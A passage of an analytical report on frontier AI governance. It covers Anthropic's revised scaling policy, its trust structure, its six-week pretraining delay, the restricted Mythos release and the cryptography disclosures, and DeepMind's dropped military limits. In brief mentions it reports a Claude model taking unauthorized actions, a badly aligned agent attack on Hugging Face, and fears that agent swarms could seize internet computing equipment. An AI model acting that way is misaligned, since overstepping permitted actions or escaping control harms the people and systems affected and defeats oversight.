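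Anthropic's answer is a version of the counterfactual argument. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. This could well happen, but Anthropic conceded in the same passage that "this situation has not yet arisen".

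Since October 2024 the policy had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without comparable ones. Anthropic deserves credit for naming this kind of exception in advance, but it rewrote the general rule before the exception applied. It also deserves credit for changing the policy openly. It could have kept the pledge and defined the missing safeguards so loosely that it would always pass, but it wrote that it had rejected this option because doing so would undermine the policy's intended spirit.

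### When Anthropic now promises to delay

Since February 2026 Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Its remaining stop conditions depend on what competitors do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, sets out these conditions for what it calls highly capable models. A model qualifies if it crosses the threshold for automating AI research, either because it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost or because such automation has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress.

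| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good |
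| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at no greater cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| Competitors are close, and at least one is careless | No specific promise, though Anthropic "would strongly consider" pausing |

The bottom row shows the situation that worries most people, and Amodei's description of the industry is close to it. He wrote in November that leading American AI companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If he is right, Anthropic will hardly ever have clear evidence that no competitor is about to catch up. Even if it did, the promise would lapse once the company decided that its lead was gone. A rival's progress can therefore release Anthropic from its promise just when the race becomes most dangerous.

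The new conditions soon had a partial test. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold for automating AI research, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain about this. Zinner (2026) pointed out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the first concerns the progress the company expects and the second concerns a single model. The announcement was fairly candid, since Anthropic could have waited for firmer evidence. But the company was also about to sell shares, and withholding such a conclusion would have risked a lawsuit.

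Under the old policy, a finding that AI was dramatically speeding up AI research would probably have forced Anthropic to pause unless it had much stronger safeguards in place, which it had never fully defined. The new policy did not clearly require it to delay anything, because OpenAI was so close.

### Who can say no

Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who oversees the policy, have the final say on most decisions about risk. Anthropic publishes a risk report on its models every three to six months, and the two decide whether the report's assessment is adequate and whether any development or release that depends on it can go ahead. The officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation".

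The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, has more limited powers:

| Decision | Who makes it | What the trust can do |
|---|---|---|
| Approving an ordinary risk report and the plans that follow from it | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Read the report and the decision afterwards |
| Approving a risk report that relies heavily on what rivals are doing | Chief executive, Responsible Scaling Officer, board and trust | Refuse approval |
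| Having outsiders review a risk report | Anthropic, which must do so in some cases | Demand a review, and reject the proposed reviewers |
| Changing the policy | Board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the officer | Give advice |
| Choosing the board | Shareholders and the trust | Elect most of the directors |

The rule about rivals is the best feature of this arrangement because people who want to go ahead have to convince two more bodies before relying on the convenient argument that "others will do it anyway". But the executives who want approval also oversee the report, so they have a lot of influence over whether the argument appears to play "a major role". The reports also follow their own schedule instead of accompanying each new model, so a release could come before the trust has approved anything.

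People who have studied the trust disagree about how much it matters. Tangermann (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* that the trust can technically override the company on safety and delay or stop a release. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told The Verge that the trustees have no authority over daily decisions, and a former employee doubted that they had "any meaningful power". The policy gives the trustees no general right to block a release, so in most cases they would have to act through the directors they elect. That is slow, and the directors could still lose, as OpenAI's board did in 2023 after using its legal powers.

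The founders have more power than the trust. Their special share gives them a narrow majority of the votes on most matters, and Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He added that the trust will run the company once enough founders have left, but said it looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, told The Verge that the public must simply decide whether to trust the founders and trustees to balance society's interests appropriately.

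The sale of shares in November changed this less than some critics feared. It initially raised $81.3 billion, and a private placement brought in another $26 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The new shareholders can't outvote the founders or replace Amodei. If they dislike a delay, they can sell, which would hurt employees who hold shares and make it more expensive to raise money. The structure protects the founders' freedom to be careful but doesn't require them to be.

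Anthropic's contracts are a bigger source of pressure. Mowshowitz put its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, which will be hard to pay for unless revenue keeps growing quickly. Suppliers can generally enforce such contracts in court, but nobody outside the company can enforce the Responsible Scaling Policy that way, and the board can amend it. In Schelling's terms, Anthropic has committed itself more firmly to growth than to caution. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) advised investors to ask whether the people who can pause a release would still do so after a missed revenue target.

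### The two essays and the November delay

In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the whole industry should slow down. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had begun to speed up its own development, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which convinced him that a swarm of agents as badly aligned as the attackers but more capable could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over much of the internet's computing equipment.

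He also said he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time could barely act on their own or deceive anyone. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI, he argued, would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models do misbehave in instructive ways, and he thought another year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. The argument is reasonable for experiments, but time in 2023 would also have been useful for writing laws and negotiating with other countries, which don't require a misbehaving model.

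Amodei proposed that companies host embedded evaluators, that democratic governments and industry agree on limits to the pace of AI, and that the United States seek agreement with China. Anthropic committed only to hosting the evaluators. In October it said it planned to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Mowshowitz read that month's prospectus as showing that Anthropic would not slow down alone. He also noted that Anthropic's core business plan was to have AI build better AI, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals if that plan failed.

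On 30 November, in his second essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had unilaterally postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the explanation that Anthropic wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security" than it had at the time. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary.

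He announced several other measures at the same time:

- Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported.
- After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, described this as an experiment.
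- It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, gave these figures.

Amodei wants a law requiring a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic's trial is less than a quarter of that minimum. The staff transfers may matter more, because a company can't quickly replace people who know how to train a frontier model. A hundred people are about 2% of a company with more than 5,000 employees, but they are a much larger share of the few with that knowledge.

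### What the delay cost

The November delay is better evidence of restraint than the pause earlier that year. Over the summer, Anthropic paused some training for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which a Claude model took unauthorized actions, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). Almost any company would stop to investigate after something like that. In November, by Amodei's account, nothing had gone wrong, and the Responsible Scaling Policy did not clearly require a delay, so Anthropic did more than it had promised.

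A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the announcement was "safety-washing". Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one group of models and been about to use its computing power for later stages of training anyway, in which case the delay would have barely slowed its work. Another commenter replied that someone inside the company would expose a fake pause. That is plausible, and the evaluators now working inside Anthropic could settle the question by comparing its training schedule before and after the decision.

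Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when competitors are only a few months apart. The shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened, so investors seemed unworried, but the rise does not prove that the delay did the company no harm. Its market value had fallen from about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading to nearer $1 trillion, so a 7% move was not remarkable. Some buyers may also have been reacting to weekend rumors that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption.

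Still, the rise weakens AI companies' frequent argument that commercial pressure prevents any one of them from slowing down alone. Anthropic did so less than two weeks after its shares began trading, and investors did not punish it that morning. They might react differently to a year's delay, or to a rival taking Anthropic's customers. But a company that can delay for six weeks should have to explain why it cannot delay for twelve.

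The delay looks much smaller when measured by how long it postpones the danger. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated the effects with a computer model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported these median results:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
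|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, if Anthropic keeps it up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

In the model, the six-week postponement of pretraining delayed dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thought this estimate was slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the postponement. These estimates depend on many uncertain assumptions and cover only the length of the delay. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its models harder to steal and better aligned, the benefit could be larger than the estimates suggest.

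Amodei and Lifland could therefore both be right, since a six-week postponement may be expensive for Anthropic and still give everyone else very little time. The expense matters more than the time gained when judging the company's sincerity, but it is almost irrelevant to whether the public is safer. The 14-day wait, which attracted less attention, may do more for public safety than the postponement.

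### Dissenters and outside critics

Jacob Coxon's resignation in September drew attention around the world. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he spoke to more than 100 protesters outside the company's San Francisco headquarters. They demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build ever more powerful AI without human guidance. Anthropic's spokesperson told Nolan that the company remained true to its vision of putting "safety and humans at the center".

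Evan Hubinger's public support for Coxon in September was more informative. As Anthropic's head of alignment science, he had strong reasons to defend the company, but he admitted that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. This makes it hard to argue that Coxon had misunderstood the state of the research. They seem to disagree mainly about whether a company without a plan should keep building while it looks for one.

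Anthropic's written rules on dissent are fairly good. It promises not to use non-disparagement agreements that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly, a kind of agreement OpenAI dropped in 2024. Staff can report violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously, and if a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one director must be able to receive it. The board hears about all such reports every quarter. Silence from Anthropic's employees is therefore somewhat better evidence of contentment than silence at OpenAI was before 2024, although many of them own shares that public criticism could devalue.

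Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, publicly criticized Anthropic's record, and Amodei replied with a list of choices that he said had lost the company money or part of its lead. He cites such choices in his second essay in support of the overall strategy. A critic's list of failures and a chief executive's list of sacrifices both leave out inconvenient cases, so neither can establish how the company usually behaves. After examining the exchange, Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a real sacrifice and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes limit its choices in ways outsiders cannot see. It is therefore hard for outsiders to judge how freely Anthropic chose to restrict the release of its Mythos model in April.

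The broadest attack came on 18 November, the day before the shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organized *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that it soon had more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates and Fields medalists. The signatories declared that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, using its reputation for safety to court investors and staff, quietly weakening its pledges, and lobbying for rules that serve its own interests.

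Critics are right that Anthropic weakened its pledges, but it is unfair to say it did so "quietly", since it published the new policy with a long explanation and a list of changes. The charge of racing is also largely accurate, although Anthropic's pause in pretraining complicates it. The accusation about lobbying is harder to judge. In his second essay, Amodei asked for government power to block dangerous models, freedom for states to pass stricter laws, and full legal liability for AI companies that fail to take reasonable care, all of which would burden Anthropic. Strict rules can still favor a rich company over smaller ones, but he could have asked for much weaker rules.

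The signatories do not agree on a remedy. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants the race to superintelligence to stop, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who is known for wanting technology to advance faster. Some signatories lead other AI companies and might gain if Anthropic's reputation suffered. So people distrust Anthropic for several reasons, some of them incompatible. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company "most likely" to "get everyone killed". A careful company with the best models could fit that description if speed affects the risk more than care does.

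The AI Futures Project's objections are more useful because they identify where its views differ from Amodei's. Lifland welcomed most of the proposed law and called the essay a step in the right direction. But Amodei thinks good choices can make the risks "very small", and he considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland and his colleagues think making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, much longer than the American lead over China. They therefore want the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China refused, they would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without falling behind.

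They disagree mostly about how long it will take to learn to align superintelligence. If an extra year or two of research would be enough, as Amodei suggests, American companies might gain that time by slowing down modestly. If it will take ten years, no American company can gain enough time by delaying its own models, and Anthropic's example matters mainly if it helps bring about an international agreement.

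Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Stopping would be an enormous sacrifice, and he may mean it. But the condition depends on what the company believes, and he named no test result, deadline or failed experiment that would trigger it, so outsiders could not tell whether it had been met.

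## Withholding a dangerous capability: Claude Mythos and the cryptography findings

In April 2026, Anthropic decided to keep a finished model, Claude Mythos Preview, off the general market because of its test results. The model could do many kinds of work but was especially good at hacking. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that it had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic offered the model only to selected organizations, so that they could fix their software before attackers had a similar model.

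### From discovery to general release

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Weeks before 7 April | Anthropic tests the model, gives some partners early access and discusses its hacking ability with US officials |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and says it has no plans for general release |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, along with Claude Mythos 5 |
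| By 16 June | The White House shuts down Anthropic's flagship models |
| 6 October | Anthropic offers security professionals three levels of access to its newer models, depending on their work |

Anthropic's announcement did not identify who made the April decision to limit the model's release. Under the company's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer usually make such decisions. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's skill at building exploits as a primary reason for the limited release. Anthropic's testers worried most about its ability to turn separate flaws into a complete attack. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in its own tests that the model could carry out attacks on vulnerable networks that would take professionals days. Anthropic also published a 244-page account of the model,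 its first for a model it was not selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

Anthropic had said from the start that it wanted to sell models of this class eventually. First it needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try them on a less capable model. That was a sensible order, but Anthropic did not say how well the safeguards had to work. When it released Fable 5 nine weeks later, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model, outsiders had no published standard to judge them by. Anthropic had also promised to report publicly on the lessons of the restricted release within 90 days, but it put Fable 5 on sale four weeks before that report was due.

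The government's part is harder to follow. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House shutdown came within a week of the June release. Months of talks with officials had evidently not settled what Anthropic could sell. The shutdown was temporary, since Anthropic was offering newer versions by October. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. This secrecy makes companies harder to judge, because a delay that looks voluntary may have been an official's idea.

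### Giving defenders a head start

Anthropic used the defensive argument to justify Project Glasswing, the program through which it shared the model. It expected others to have the same ability soon, including some who would not use it safely, so it wanted defenders to have it first. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software.

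Starting with widely used software makes sense because one repair can protect millions of people. But Anthropic did not name the 40 or explain how it chose them. It was deciding who would get protection first, which is a lot of public responsibility for a private company. Anthropic seemed to recognize this and suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best place for such work.

In April, Anthropic reported finding "thousands" of flaws but gave no total for flaws fixed. It described three examples, one of them 27 years old, and said the software's maintainers had repaired all three. For many others it published a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that reveals nothing about a document but lets anyone check later that nobody has altered it. Once a flaw is fixed and Anthropic publishes the details, outsiders can confirm that the company had them in April, which is a better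 check than is available for most claims about secret capabilities.

Some of the clearest figures on repairs come from the Firefox browser. According to 80,000 Hours' *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, its developers fixed roughly 25 security flaws a month in 2025 and about 65 a month in February and March 2026, when they had a new automated search system and an older Claude model. In April they fixed 423, including 271 found by the search system running Mythos. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that the security company Palo Alto Networks found 75 flaws using models from Anthropic and OpenAI, compared with its usual 5 to 10 a month.

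The head start may have been short. By mid-May, outside tests suggested that a specialized OpenAI model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, matched Mythos at finding flaws and writing exploits. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* reports a June warning from the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand that "the timeline is not years, it is months". Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in late August, Anthropic, OpenAI and more than 100 other companies were still warning of a "limited window" to protect hospitals, water plants and other infrastructure. Many such organizations are slow to install security updates, as WannaCry showed, so nine weeks could have protected only some of them.

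### What the outside review found

Finding a flaw and building an exploit for it are different skills, and an attacker needs both. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence on each. For exploits, it combined about 15 tests into a single index. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (plausible range 3 to 13), and OpenAI's general model GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5). Some people had thought the two models were equal because they looked at results from an early version of Mythos, or at tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

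Anthropic had reported a more famous figure: Mythos could build a working Firefox exploit 72% of the time, compared with 1% for its predecessor. *Against credulous AI hype* points out that the test left out some of the browser's critical defenses, and that Mythos nearly always relied on two flaws that have since been fixed. This is a good reason not to quote the 72% as a success rate against real browsers. It weakens Epoch AI's conclusion less, because the index does not include that test. However, at least one test in the index also switched off standard defenses.

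Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos was better at finding flaws. Serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organizations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just given away up to $100 million worth of use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily checked software, had already used several AI tools. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms.

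IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* takes the opposite view, that discovering unknown flaws is the model's most important advance. The dispute is partly about what counts as finding a flaw. The security company AISLE showed that small, freely available models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had advertised. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* includes the reply that even leading models missed them without hints. Recognizing a flaw in a short passage of code is easier than finding it in a whole program. Still, Epoch AI's caution seems right, because most of the published figures do not compare old and new models on the same budget.

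These results support Anthropic's case for withholding Mythos from the general public better than its case for giving the model to defenders. There was good reason to withhold it, because the danger came mainly from its ability to write exploits, which was much greater than that of older models. Defenders benefited mainly from its ability to find flaws, but older models were already good at this, so software makers could have done much of Glasswing's work earlier with models already on sale, if someone had paid for it. Mythos did save them time, because it could test whether a suspected flaw was real by trying to exploit it, and so raised fewer false alarms.

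### Publicity and lost sales

*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* reports that Schneier called the Mythos episode a marketing stunt. Epoch AI's findings on exploits make that charge easier to answer, because they show that older models couldn't do everything Mythos could.

Even a true warning that a model is too dangerous to sell can be excellent publicity, because it tells customers that the model is the best available. By May, according to Axios, major companies and governments were "clamoring" to get Mythos and its OpenAI rival. Anthropic filed to sell shares in June, when a reputation for having the strongest model and the most caution was especially valuable.

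The usual reply is that withholding the model cost Anthropic revenue. Anthropic gave up nine weeks of general sales of its best product and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It also gave participants $100 million in free usage credits, which probably cost it less than that because companies normally value such credits at the price customers pay. After using up their credits, participants could keep using the model at $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens. The lost sales depend on how many other customers would have paid such prices and whether Anthropic had the computing power to serve them, and outsiders know neither.

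Both sides can be right. Anthropic probably gave up some money, so the April decision was an act of restraint, but it probably also recovered part of the loss through the attention it received. That makes the episode a poor guide to what the company would do if caution cost as much and nobody noticed.

OpenAI may also have followed Anthropic's example. When it prepared to release GPT-6 Astra in September, it initially limited the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic's idea of a race to the top predicts this kind of imitation, although OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to limit access after the attack on Hugging Face.

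### The cryptography findings

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages, passwords and payments private. A software maker can often fix an ordinary flaw within weeks, but replacing a widely used cryptographic method can take years because many devices and programs depend on it.

Anthropic published its first cryptography findings openly. In July, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described weaknesses that researchers had found using Mythos Preview, none of which affected systems in use. On 30 November, the company published theoretical work on the post-quantum standards, newer methods meant to withstand future quantum computers. Outside cryptographers found the work interesting but saw no threat to cryptography in use.

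Two days later, the US government revealed that AI companies had privately reported other discoveries. In a joint statement, the White House cyber office (ONCD) and two security agencies, the NSA and CISA, said these affected "some cryptography currently in use" but posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

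In their own account, published on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) wrote that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, had always existed and did not affect the post-quantum standards. They also said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They withheld their methods, the exact dates of discovery and the names of the affected algorithms. Both promised to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned. Moving early will cost them money, so the promise is some evidence that they take the problem seriously.

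Britain's National Cyber Security Centre provided the strongest outside confirmation. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use, but posed no immediate threat. He had learned of it from the United States through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). The centre did not change its timetable, under which the most important systems should move by the end of 2030.

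Officials have therefore vouched that the weaknesses are real, but the public still doesn't know how serious they are. Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government had said whether the findings weaken the affected methods or break them completely. VandeHei reported that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

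Partial disclosure also did some harm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) described a week of mixed messages that confused even security experts, while the price of Bitcoin plunged. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) warned that frightened organizations might rush the change and knock important systems offline. Soghoian understood that the experts who knew the details were sworn to secrecy, and he wanted the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak. Those cryptographers could have told the public how worried to be without explaining how an attack would work.

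Still, the companies' publication choices look fairly consistent. Anthropic published when no system in use was at risk and withheld details when one was. A company that wanted only publicity would have had less reason to keep its most impressive result vague.

### Building, release and publication

| Stage | Claude Mythos | Cryptography findings |
|---|---|---|
| Building or research | Continued | Reportedly paused at the NSA's request |
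| Release | Restricted for nine weeks, then allowed with safeguards | Stronger safeguards on commercial and internal models |
| Publication | Many details withheld until a fix is ready | Algorithms, methods and dates withheld |

Anthropic's restraint over Mythos did not extend to development. Mythos 5, ready two months after the April announcement, was modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, and newer versions followed. Each one increased the damage the model could do if its safeguards failed or somebody stole it. Anthropic could answer that rivals were close behind and that defenders needed strong models too. But it was asking the world to speed up security repairs while it kept improving the capability that made them urgent.

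The cryptography research did stop, though apparently because the government asked. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two unnamed sources who said Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all paused such work at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October and Google since November. VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had complied. If the remaining obstacle to breaking some encryption really was computing power, any company that paused was holding back from building the capability itself.

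Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention the pause in their joint statement, and they argued against slowing legitimate research. They noted that American labs are not the only ones, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that adversaries will make similar discoveries anyway. This counterfactual argument has better evidence than usual, because two companies had found weaknesses independently. It is less certain how soon a third would do so. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones.

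But intelligence officials also feared that China could steal the American work. The theft of EternalBlue from the NSA makes that fear reasonable, and stopping the research would avoid creating another attack that could be stolen. The case for continuing therefore depends on whether defenders need the finished result or can start replacing the old methods based on what the companies already know. The NSA's instructions of 2 December suggest that they can start now, although further research could help them decide which systems to change first.

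The NSA is considering security clearances for people who do sensitive cryptography research at AI companies, and a "first look" at important findings. Sam Altman said the government was right to make such decisions. Soghoian replied that nobody can "maintain a monopoly over math", and foreign researchers at American companies could lose access to their own work. The NSA both breaks and protects codes, so it has the same conflict of interest here as it does with software flaws. Its public call to abandon the weak methods is evidence against the suspicion that it wants to keep the discoveries for itself. But the change will take years, and in the meantime an agency with a first look could exploit weaknesses that the public cannot identify.

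## Google DeepMind: safety conditions inside a larger company

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their own safety promises and can rewrite them, but the founders of DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, had to get theirs from a buyer. When Google bought the company for $600 million in January 2014, the founders reportedly secured two conditions: an ethics board would oversee DeepMind's most powerful technology, and Google would keep its AI out of military use. In April 2026 Google signed a deal that lets the Pentagon use Gemini, the family of models DeepMind builds, on classified networks for any lawful government purpose.

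### What Google agreed to in 2014

Nobody has published the sale agreement, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from anonymous sources. The fullest account is Hodson's 2019 magazine article, *DeepMind and Google*. A person familiar with the deal told him that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement that gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever DeepMind created it. Another source said that all three founders sat on the board.

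In January 2016 Demis Hassabis, a DeepMind founder and for many years its chief executive, told a Guardian reporter, "We have convened our ethics board, that's progressing very well", according to *Deep Mind* (2018), a copy of the newspaper's article. But TIME reported in 2024 that the board had met only once. Andreas Kirsch, then a DeepMind research scientist, dated that meeting to 2015 and called it informal, in a timeline quoted in *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*. If both accounts are right, the board had already held its only meeting when Hassabis said it was progressing well.

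| Reported condition | Evidence for it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Google would set up an ethics board | Hassabis's public statement in 2016 | DeepMind never named the members, and TIME reported a single meeting |
| The board would control any AGI | One unnamed person, quoted by Hodson | DeepMind declined to answer questions about the contract |
| Google would not put DeepMind's AI to military or surveillance use | Reporting by TIME, which did not name a source for it | Google sold DeepMind technology to militaries through its cloud business |

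The contract may still be in force. If Hodson's source described it correctly, it applies only to AGI, so Google could sell today's models to an army without breaching it. Its value as a commitment is also doubtful, because the public cannot enforce a contract it has never seen and the founders would have to sue their own employer to enforce it.

### The attempt to become more independent

DeepMind's leaders later sought a structure that depended less on Google's goodwill. Their proposals included a partial spinout and a legal form that nonprofit groups use. Google's parent company, Alphabet, ended the talks in late April 2021, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), which summarized a Wall Street Journal report. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives was to review DeepMind's work instead.

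The founders had little to bargain with because Google owned the company and paid its bills, and DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017 alone. Their main leverage was the threat that they and their researchers might leave, which is hard to repeat. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other big AI laboratory, to form Google DeepMind.

After the failure, Hassabis decided to put the energy that had gone into the "trustless negotiation" into "creating real trust" with Google's leaders. He said that "safety isn't about governance structures" and doubted that a governance board would do the right thing in a crisis. OpenAI's experience in 2023 gives his view some support, since its board had full legal power to fire Sam Altman, but he was reinstated.

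Alex Turner, a safety researcher who left DeepMind in June 2026, answered this in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026). He argued that an executive who takes part in the decisions faces the same crisis as a board would, but with less transparency and with shares and friendships at stake. Turner has the better argument. Personal trust can work well between two people, but outsiders can't inspect it, and it ends when one of them changes jobs.

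### Project Maven and the AI Principles

Google's best-known limit on military work came from its staff. In 2018 thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and Google decided not to renew its contract. It then published AI Principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose was to injure people and surveillance that violated international norms. The same year Google dropped its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon contract, a costly act of restraint, although it might not have won.

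The principles never ruled out selling AI to armed forces, and Google's cloud business sold it to them. In May 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of the staff, signed a letter asking their leaders to cut off military users and create a body to keep them out. At a staff meeting in June, chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim replied that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and that Google's cloud customers had to follow its terms of service. This didn't answer the staff's complaint, which was about what Google sold. Several Google workers told TIME that the company can see little of how government customers use its systems, so it might be unable to tell whether they follow the terms. Another employee said of military contracts, "I do think this isn't really our decision any more".

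On 4 February 2025 Google removed the passages on weapons and surveillance from its principles. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reported that Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". He gave further reasons in an interview for Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). He said that capable models were now widely available and that much of the technology had become "commoditized". He also said that Western democratic values were under threat, so Google was "duty bound" to help where it was "uniquely suited". He still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision.

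These reasons partly undercut each other. If many companies can supply much the same model, the Pentagon loses little when Google refuses, and Google has no special duty to provide one. Hassabis could argue that Google is uniquely good at certain things, such as the defenses against cyberattacks and biological attacks he mentioned, but that would justify only an exception for defensive work, and Google deleted the whole list.

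Hassabis also said that "our values and our intent has not changed". That may be true of his intentions, but the rule changed a great deal. Under the 2018 text, an outsider who found a weapons project could in principle have shown that Google had broken its commitment. Google now promises that benefits will substantially outweigh harms, as judged by Google itself.

### The Pentagon deal and its critics

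The new rule was tested a year later, when the Pentagon pressed AI companies to accept "all lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon labeled it a supply-chain risk. Google signed a deal, and OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed similar ones. Turner wrote that Google had conceded it "can't veto usage", according to Fortune (2026). He considered the ethical language in Google's contract weaker than OpenAI's because it states only what the military "should not" do and is not binding.

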